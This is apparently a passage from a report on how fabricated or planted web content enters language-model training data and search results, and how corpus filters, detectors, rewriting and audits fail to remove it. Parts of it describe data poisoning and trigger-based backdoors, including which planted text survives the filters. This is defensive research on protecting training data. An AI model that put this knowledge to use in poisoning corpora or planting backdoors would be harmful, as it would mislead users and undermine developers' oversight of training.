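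The institute's site was registered in February 2025, so models whose training text ended earlier could serve as controls. OpenAI judged the campaign's human audience to be small. Most of the promotional posts got few views, although associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI does not claim that the site reached any model's training data.

As a more direct test, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called "bixonimania", supposedly a skin condition around the eyes linked to screen use. It appeared in early 2024 in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The preprints stated that they were made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

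In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes giving chatbots the symptoms of the invented disease, bixonimania, without naming it. The chatbots first suggested ordinary conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then offered bixonimania after the conversation had ruled those out and turned to screen time. A peer-reviewed article later cited the disease as real, which gave chatbots a more credible source for it.

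A chatbot is very unlikely to produce such a name by chance, so the invented text must have reached it. If the user had supplied the name, the chatbot might have accepted the premise of the question. But the name alone does not show whether the text came through training or search. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how Common Crawl feeds training, and was surprised that chatbots picked up the material immediately. That speed suggests they found it through search, since a new page takes much longer to reach a model through training. Asking the same questions with search off would have helped determine the source.

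### Separating the two routes

An assessor can start by asking each question many times with search off and many times with search on. A programming interface that lets the assessor leave out the search tool is better for this than a chatbot app, which may search without making it obvious. A false claim that appears with search off did not come from a page fetched for that answer, but the model could still be guessing or agreeing with a leading question. If the claim does not appear, the model may still have learned it, since models trained on false capital cities often gave them only when the question resembled the training text.

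If the claim appears in more answers with search on, retrieval is probably responsible. Blocking particular sites can test whether those sites matter. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for one answer with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), but the test was too small to detect a modest effect. Other pages may also have carried the same claims.

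The next comparison is between a model trained before the claim was published and one trained afterwards, both with search off. The older model cannot have learned the claim in training, so if it repeats the claim, it must be guessing or taking it from the question. The publication date used should be when the claim first appeared anywhere, since a Pravda article from 2025 may repeat something that RT published in 2022. The newer model will usually differ in size and post-training too, so if it repeats this one claim more often, that does not prove that the page was the cause.

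Citations can identify pages that a chatbot found, but they do not prove that it relied on them. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers. Missing citations do not prove that a chatbot answered from training, either. In GDI's test, Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used. A log of every page retrieved is better evidence than the links shown to a user.

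Finally, the assessor needs false claims that nobody has published. These should match the published falsehoods in subject, length and plausibility, and the questions about them should be equally leading. The assessor can then measure how often the model accepts any false claim of that kind. The assessor should write new claims for each round, because a provider might train on the questions it receives.

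Together, these tests give an estimate for each route. With search off,

training effect = (published − unpublished, newer model) − (published − unpublished, older model)

and for the newer model,

retrieval effect = (published − unpublished, search on) − (published − unpublished, search off)

Here is an example with invented results.

| Model and setting | Published false claims repeated (%) | Unpublished false claims repeated (%) |
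|---|---|---|
| Older model, search off | 12 | 11 |
| Newer model, search off | 18 | 12 |
| Newer model, search on | 40 | 10 |

The training effect is (18 − 12) − (12 − 11), or 5 percentage points, and the retrieval effect is (40 − 10) − (18 − 12), or 24 points. An audit that reported only the 40 percent would not show that most of it came from search. If there were 200 claims of each type and the four rates in each formula were independent, the margin of error would be about 9 points for the training effect and 11 for the retrieval effect. The retrieval effect would be clear, but the training effect could easily be zero.

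Even a clear training effect would not show that Pravda was the source, because the network copies so much of its material from elsewhere. To trace the effect to Pravda, the assessor would need to find something that appears only on Pravda sites, such as a distinctive translation error, either in the model's answers with search off or in the training corpus.

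## Filtering a corpus and checking what remains

Nobody can read billions of documents, so developers run them through a series of automatic filters, usually starting with those that need the least compute. Most filters check a page's address, its form or its resemblance to other text. They remove a great deal of spam and repetition, but few can distinguish a false statement from a true one in the same style. An assessor therefore needs to know what each filter measures and to check the corpus again after they have all run.

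Three open English collections built from Common Crawl show how this works in practice: Dolma 3, which was used to train Olmo 3; FineWeb, the predecessor of FineWeb2; and DCLM, which came from a benchmark for comparing ways to choose training text.

### Blocklists and rule filters

A blocklist rejects a page by its address, before any program processes the text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million domains combined with a score for suspicious words in the address. Several pipelines use a public list called UT1. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), UT1 sorts sites by themes such as adult content, gambling and blogs, and schools usually use it to control internet access.

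Such a list removes known adult and gambling sites with little computation. Because it checks only addresses, an invented local newspaper stays in the corpus unless someone has already listed its domain. In *FLUX*, checking domains against UT1 removed only 0.26 percent of tokens, and three filters for words in the address removed less than 0.1 percent more. Filtering by address also removes some good text. The UT1 adult list includes social networks where only some posts are adult, and a filter that ignores word boundaries could reject a page about the county of Essex.

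Rule filters, which check features such as length and repetition, remove far more. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much text such rules keep in a sample of about 670 million tokens from the raw collection behind DCLM.

| Filters applied to the raw sample | Tokens left (%) |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, alone | 50.4 |
| Limit on repetition, alone | 45.3 |
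| English only, alone | 28.2 |
| These and similar rules, as in RefinedWeb | 13.0 |
| Deduplication and a quality classifier as well, as in DCLM | 2.1 |

The full DCLM collection keeps about 1 percent of Common Crawl. Its filtering rules effectively remove keyword lists, broken templates and pages in other languages, but a fabricated article written in ordinary sentences has all the features they select for.

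Filters can also remove a lot of good text when it is of an unusual kind. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Yage Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 documents of genuine technical documentation through reproductions of several pipelines. FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3 percent of them, while the pipeline for C4, an older corpus, kept 55.3 percent. Because the documents were the same, the difference comes entirely from the pipelines' rules.

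### Deduplication

Deduplication catches exact and near copies but misses many spun pages, and its effect also depends on which documents developers compare. Dolma 3's developers searched for exact copies across all 104 crawls at once, while FineWeb's developers deduplicated each crawl separately. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese models, also deduplicates its crawls separately. With this method, a page that stays online through ten crawls can remain in the corpus ten times, whether it is a good encyclopedia entry or a false biography.

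Removing those repeats also discards some information. *Olmo 3* describes the number of copies as a weak sign of quality, with more copies suggesting a better document. A network of scraped copies would also raise that number. The Olmo developers removed nearly all repetition and later added some back by repeating documents with high quality scores.

They also removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly a paragraph, but kept at least one copy of each. This cut the remaining text by 14 percent. Much of what they removed was menus and footers, but the same step could remove a court's statement from all but one of the news articles that quoted it.

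Combining finished corpora reintroduces duplicates. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on models small enough for personal devices, describes a mixture that included Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Deduplicating the whole mixture removed 11.6 percent of its tokens, mostly text that these web corpora shared. A developer who skipped that step could train on the same false article three times, even if each corpus contained it only once.

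### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier's scores depend on who chose its examples of good text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) explains that the DCLM classifier learned to separate chosen reference documents from ordinary web text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) identifies those documents as highly rated answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a collection of synthetic instructions and responses, so some of the examples of good text were machine-written. The Dolma 3 classifier used the same two sources plus two collections of chatbot conversations.

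For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model rated sample pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and a small classifier learned to imitate the ratings. Developers usually keep pages that the classifier scores 3 or higher.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether such scores depend on substance or style. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in an encyclopedic style while preserving the information, then scored both versions. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and across three classifiers, 5 to 7 percent of pages went from rejected to accepted. The exact rates are uncertain because the automatic restyling may have changed some content, but occasional errors would not easily explain why average scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

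Part of the problem is the language model's ratings, which the classifiers imitate. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people rate each of 100 pages by the same criteria, the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most with restyling, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller.

Classifiers remove a lot of junk, which may be their main benefit. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that this kind of filter favours the good examples that differ most from ordinary web text, rather than simply selecting pages that resemble the good set as a whole. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that classifiers can remove good writing in dialect or colloquial language. Filtering for educational content also favours some subjects over others, and can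 make a model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy.

The classifier's mistakes matter more when developers repeat the text it scores highest. The Olmo developers set a maximum of seven copies. In one example from *Olmo 3*, they drop the lowest-scoring 40 percent of a topic and include seven copies of the top 5 percent. A well-written false page in that top group would appear seven times in the training mix, even after deduplication had reduced it to one copy.

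### Detectors of machine-written text

A developer could also remove every document that a detector flags as machine-written. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 24 percent are machine-written. The detector flags 80 percent of the machine-written documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human-written ones.

| | Before (millions) | Removed (millions) | Left (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
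| Machine-written | 240 | 192 | 48 |
| Human-written | 760 | 7.6 | 752.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 199.6 | 800.4 |

Filtering reduces the machine-written share to 48/800.4, or 6 percent. About 96 percent of the removed documents were machine-written, so the filter seems worth using if the two error rates are right.

These error rates may well be wrong for web pages. If the detector caught only half of the machine-written documents, for instance because newer models wrote many of them, 13.8 percent of the remaining documents would be machine-written. If it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of human text, the rate Visokay and colleagues found on old English pages, it would remove 34 million human-written documents instead of 7.6 million. Those losses would be concentrated in particular page templates and famous texts.

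Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. He, Govindan and colleagues cite a benchmark on which lowering Binoculars' false-positive rate from 5 to 1 percent raised its miss rate from 20 to 27 percent. In the example above, that change would keep 30.4 million more human-written documents in the corpus, but also 16.8 million more machine-written ones.

Judging a whole site is more accurate than judging a single page. In tests by He, Govindan and colleagues, using 15 pages per site instead of one cut the miss rate from about 15 to 1.5 percent. However, only 117,069 of the 1.3 million sites they sampled had 15 suitable pages, and rejecting a site also removes any human-written pages on it.

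Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would remove accurate pages and keep false ones that people wrote. Developers also don't treat machine-written text as bad in itself. For example, sources labelled synthetic supply about 57 percent of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training.

### Why a lower share can leave a planted set untouched

Suppose the same billion documents included 1,000 planted pages, or 0.0001 percent of the total. After filtering, 200 would remain if language models wrote them and the detector caught them at its average rate, or about 990 if people wrote them. The machine-written share would fall from 24 to 6 percent in both cases, so the drop wouldn't show how many planted pages were left.

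The detector's average sensitivity is also a poor guide to how well it will do on a particular set of pages. A sensitivity of 80 percent is an average over many models, subjects and styles. Planted pages may all come from one model and share one style, and the detector could then catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

Filtering can increase the planted pages' share of the corpus. If all 1,000 survived while the corpus shrank to 800 million documents, their share would rise by a quarter. For a simple backdoor, the number of planted documents seems to matter more than their share. To check whether filtering removed a planted set, the developers would need to look for that set, or at least for the kinds of pages it might contain.

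### Provenance and date limits

Provenance filters use evidence about where a page came from, such as its publisher and the date of capture. The simplest is a date limit. A corpus of pages captured before ChatGPT's release contains very little machine-written text, regardless of how a detector classifies it. It still contains older spun pages, conspiracy sites and fake authors, and it lacks everything people have learned since. The date must come from the crawler's records, because a publisher can put any date on a page.

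A corpus may have several cutoff dates. In Dolma 3, the general web pages stop at the end of 2024, a set of mathematical web pages in September 2024, arXiv papers in April 2023 and Wikipedia in March 2023. To judge whether a false claim could have entered the corpus, an assessor needs the date for each source. A hoax added to Wikipedia in 2024, after the Wikipedia cutoff, could still have entered through a web page that copied it.

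Developers could also restrict recent text to publishers whose identity and ownership they have checked. This would exclude most anonymous content farms, but also new local newspapers, personal sites and much of the web in languages with fewer speakers. It would not have caught the Iranian operation's columns, which appeared in genuine newspapers. Checks for domains that have changed owners, or for comments that appear between crawls, address narrower risks.

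Blocklists of known bad sources can help without anyone having to judge the text. Yage Zhang and colleagues studied two kinds of tool used against AI crawlers: decoy mazes of generated pages, and a service that supplies deliberately faulty text and code. They followed up public posts about the tools and identified 564 distinct documents of tool output that Common Crawl had stored in the first half of 2026. They also found 4,353 documents from two sites that weren't named in any of the posts. A blocklist based only on the posts would have missed 88.5 percent of the output they found.

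### Rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, as the Olmo developers did with mathematical pages for midtraining. Rewriting changes a document's form but doesn't assess the document, so its effect on planted text depends on whether the harm comes from the text's form or its meaning.

Graf and colleagues tested this with four kinds of planted text. For each kind, they took more than 250 pages that had already passed the Dolma 3 filters, inserted the text and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages a paragraph at a time.

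| Planted text | What had to survive | Documents in which it did (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense after a trigger | Trigger and nonsense | 1.2 |
| Repetition of a question after a trigger | Exact repetition | 1.0 |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7 |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3 |

Rewriting removed almost all of the unnatural text but kept about two-thirds of the biased claims, which makes sense because a good paraphrase preserves a passage's meaning. In the third row, the harmful answers survived in 70 percent of documents, although few still had the trigger. A model trained on such pages might learn from the harmful content without acquiring the backdoor.

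These rates come from one rewriting model with one set of instructions, and another model judged whether most of the content had survived. Graf and colleagues did not train a model on the rewritten pages, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect would remain.

Rewriting can also damage good documents by losing exact quotations, rare words and regional usage, or by adding mistakes. It turns a human-written corpus into a machine-written one, and it may remove odd phrases that would help an auditor trace a page to its source. Developers who rewrite text should keep the original and its web address with the new version.

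### Audits by people and agents

An audit can find problems that nobody wrote a filter for. A reader can notice that a site mixes casino advertising with medical advice, or that 50 local newspapers share a staff photo. But people read slowly, and their findings apply only to the version of the corpus they read.

Šuppa and colleagues addressed this by turning each of their AI agent's findings into a small test, like those programmers write for software. Each test combines the agent's selection rule with a limit on how many documents should match it, and developers can run it on every new crawl without a language model.

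The full set of tests took 0.7 seconds to run on 26.5 million Slovak documents because the rules used addresses and scores already stored in the corpus. Having the same language model classify every document would have cost about $90,000 with the researchers' software, or $12,000 at the basic price for tokens. This comparison slightly overstates the savings because it leaves out the earlier cost of computing the stored scores.

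The agent was not clearly better at finding defects than simpler methods. When Šuppa and colleagues gave the same model 300 documents chosen by a fixed rule, it found two to four problems that the speaker's labels supported, while the agent found two or three. The best of these simpler runs cost less than half as much as an agent run. Reusable tests are therefore worth having even if a person finds the problems by reading a random sample.

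A test can catch the return of a known problem but may miss it if a content farm moves to another hosting service. Deleting the whole group of pages from the Slovak content farm could also discard roughly 370,000 usable documents, because about a quarter of the sampled pages were not defective. The labels also don't show how many similar pages the rule missed.

Language models are less reliable at judging whether a document is correct. Yage Zhang and colleagues had three people look for factual and logical errors in samples from the poisoning service. Their agreement with one another was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the human labels at only 0.16 to 0.57.

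### Correct form and false content

The clearest test of the filters' shared weakness used those same samples. The service's output looks like ordinary documentation and source code but contains invented facts, misused functions and broken logic. The readers found that 66.5 percent of the 164 code samples and 69.6 percent of the 158 text samples were defective.

Yage Zhang and colleagues then ran the service's code through the curation pipeline for StarCoder2, an open programming model. The pipeline kept 93.6 percent of it, compared with 95.0 percent of real code from GitHub. Of the audited samples that passed, 65.2 percent were defective, almost the same rate as before filtering. The pipeline checks features such as structure and syntax, and 99.7 percent of the service's code was syntactically valid, but valid code can still do the opposite of what is described.

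Results for the text varied much more.

| Text | Kept by FineWeb pipeline (%) | Kept by C4 pipeline (%) | Kept by DCLM pipeline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the poisoning service | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |

The DCLM pipeline rejected nearly all of the genuine documentation along with the poison, so its rejections don't show that it detected the poison. Run alone, its quality classifier scored 42.6 percent of the service's text above the threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the raw crawl. One rule about the makeup of words caused most of the removals of the service's text, and it removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. None of the pipelines removed the service's text for being wrong. The text survived at higher rates than raw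 pages partly because only 28.1 percent of the raw sample was in English.

Yage Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with three published sets of poisoned documents. They paired each document with its clean original and ran both through the filters. Survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned versions sometimes had the higher rate.

At least one decoy page has reached a released corpus. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb that came from two 2025 crawls, more than 443 million documents in total. The crawls had captured 36 pages from one decoy maze, and one of them was in FineWeb. The page was incoherent, but the language filter had scored it as English with 98.5 percent confidence. When the researchers ran archived decoy pages through their own reproduction of the pipeline, 3 percent passed. That is close to one in 36, which is some evidence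 that their simulations are realistic. A single page of nonsense is very unlikely to affect a model.

The faulty code would reach a corpus like StarCoder2's only if someone uploaded it to a public repository, because StarCoder2's developers took their code from such repositories. Yage Zhang and colleagues tested only open pipelines and did not train a model on any of the output.

Whether imperfect filtering matters depends on what kind of bad text remains. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on raw Common Crawl samples and on filtered versions. Most of the filters improved the small models, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text if they trained on it for long enough. Adding documents of random strings or shuffled words also did these larger models little harm. For the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that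 raw text would give better results only with about 2,000 times the computation of a recent leading training run, so filters remain useful for now.

That experiment measured how well models predict text, not whether they state facts correctly. Mohri and colleagues say that false content could do harm when it looks like high-quality text, but suggest that such content is rare. For exam questions in four school and university subjects, they found at least ten times as many documents supporting the correct answer as contradicting it. But their documents all predate 2023, and there is a lot of reliable writing about exam subjects. The ratio could be far worse for an obscure company or a recent event.

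Programs can test some content directly for truth. They can check whether the functions in a piece of code exist, run the code to see what it does, and compare medical statements with a database. These checks take more work than counting symbols, and they cover only claims for which a reliable answer is already available.

### Checks after filtering

An assessor can start by listing the domains that supply the most text. The list should count tokens as well as documents, group subdomains by hosting service and count text again each time the training mix repeats it. Comparing it with the same list from before filtering shows which publishers' share of the corpus grew. A site that rises from 0.1 to 1 percent is worth inspecting, even if it grew because it is well written. This check finds large content farms but not propaganda that thousands of unrelated sites have copied.

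A random sample of the retained text covers those smaller sources. Reviewers should see the text exactly as the model will, then look up the archived page and check some of its factual claims. They should also read a sample of what each filter removed, because the retained text cannot show how much good material the filter discarded.

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. If readers find no fabricated pages among *n* random documents, the 95 percent upper limit on the share is approximately

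3 / *n*

If a random sample of 3,000 documents contains no fabricated pages, such pages could still make up as much as 0.1 percent of the corpus. In the filtered corpus of 800 million documents, that would be 800,000 pages. If the corpus contained only the 1,000 planted pages, the chance of drawing even one of them in the sample would be about 0.4 percent. Sampling can measure common problems, but finding a rare planted set requires searching for a feature its pages share.

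Developers can test the filters by adding harmless documents to a private copy of the raw crawl and counting how many remain after filtering, much as Graf and colleagues did with comments. The test documents should be added before text extraction, so that the test covers every stage. They should also differ enough from one another that deduplication does not remove them for being too similar. The developers need to record each test document and keep this copy of the crawl out of training.

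Matched pairs make the test more informative. Suppose developers write two versions of each of 500 short articles about fictional towns, one that agrees with an invented reference page and one that contradicts it. If 210 of the consistent versions and 205 of the contradictory ones pass the filters, the survival rates are 42 and 41 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference. That result would give no sign that the filters use the reference page. Developers could also add reworded copies and pages with false bylines to see which filtering step, if any, removes each kind.

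Finally, developers can test whether a filter changes what models learn by training models with and without it. The Olmo developers tested candidate data by continuing to train a model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then comparing the result with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. To test a filter, developers could train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered corpus, using the same total number of tokens for each. A third model, trained on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random, would show whether any difference came from which text the filter removed or just from using a smaller corpus.

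Researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several model sizes, since Mohri and colleagues found that the better corpus for a small model can be worse for a larger one. Besides general benchmarks, the tests should include facts that the removed pages mention, equally obscure facts that they do not, and decisions that depend on both. Several training runs for each corpus would show how much the scores vary by chance. These tests could still miss a hidden backdoor, because two models that differ only in their response to an unknown trigger would give similar answers to every test question.
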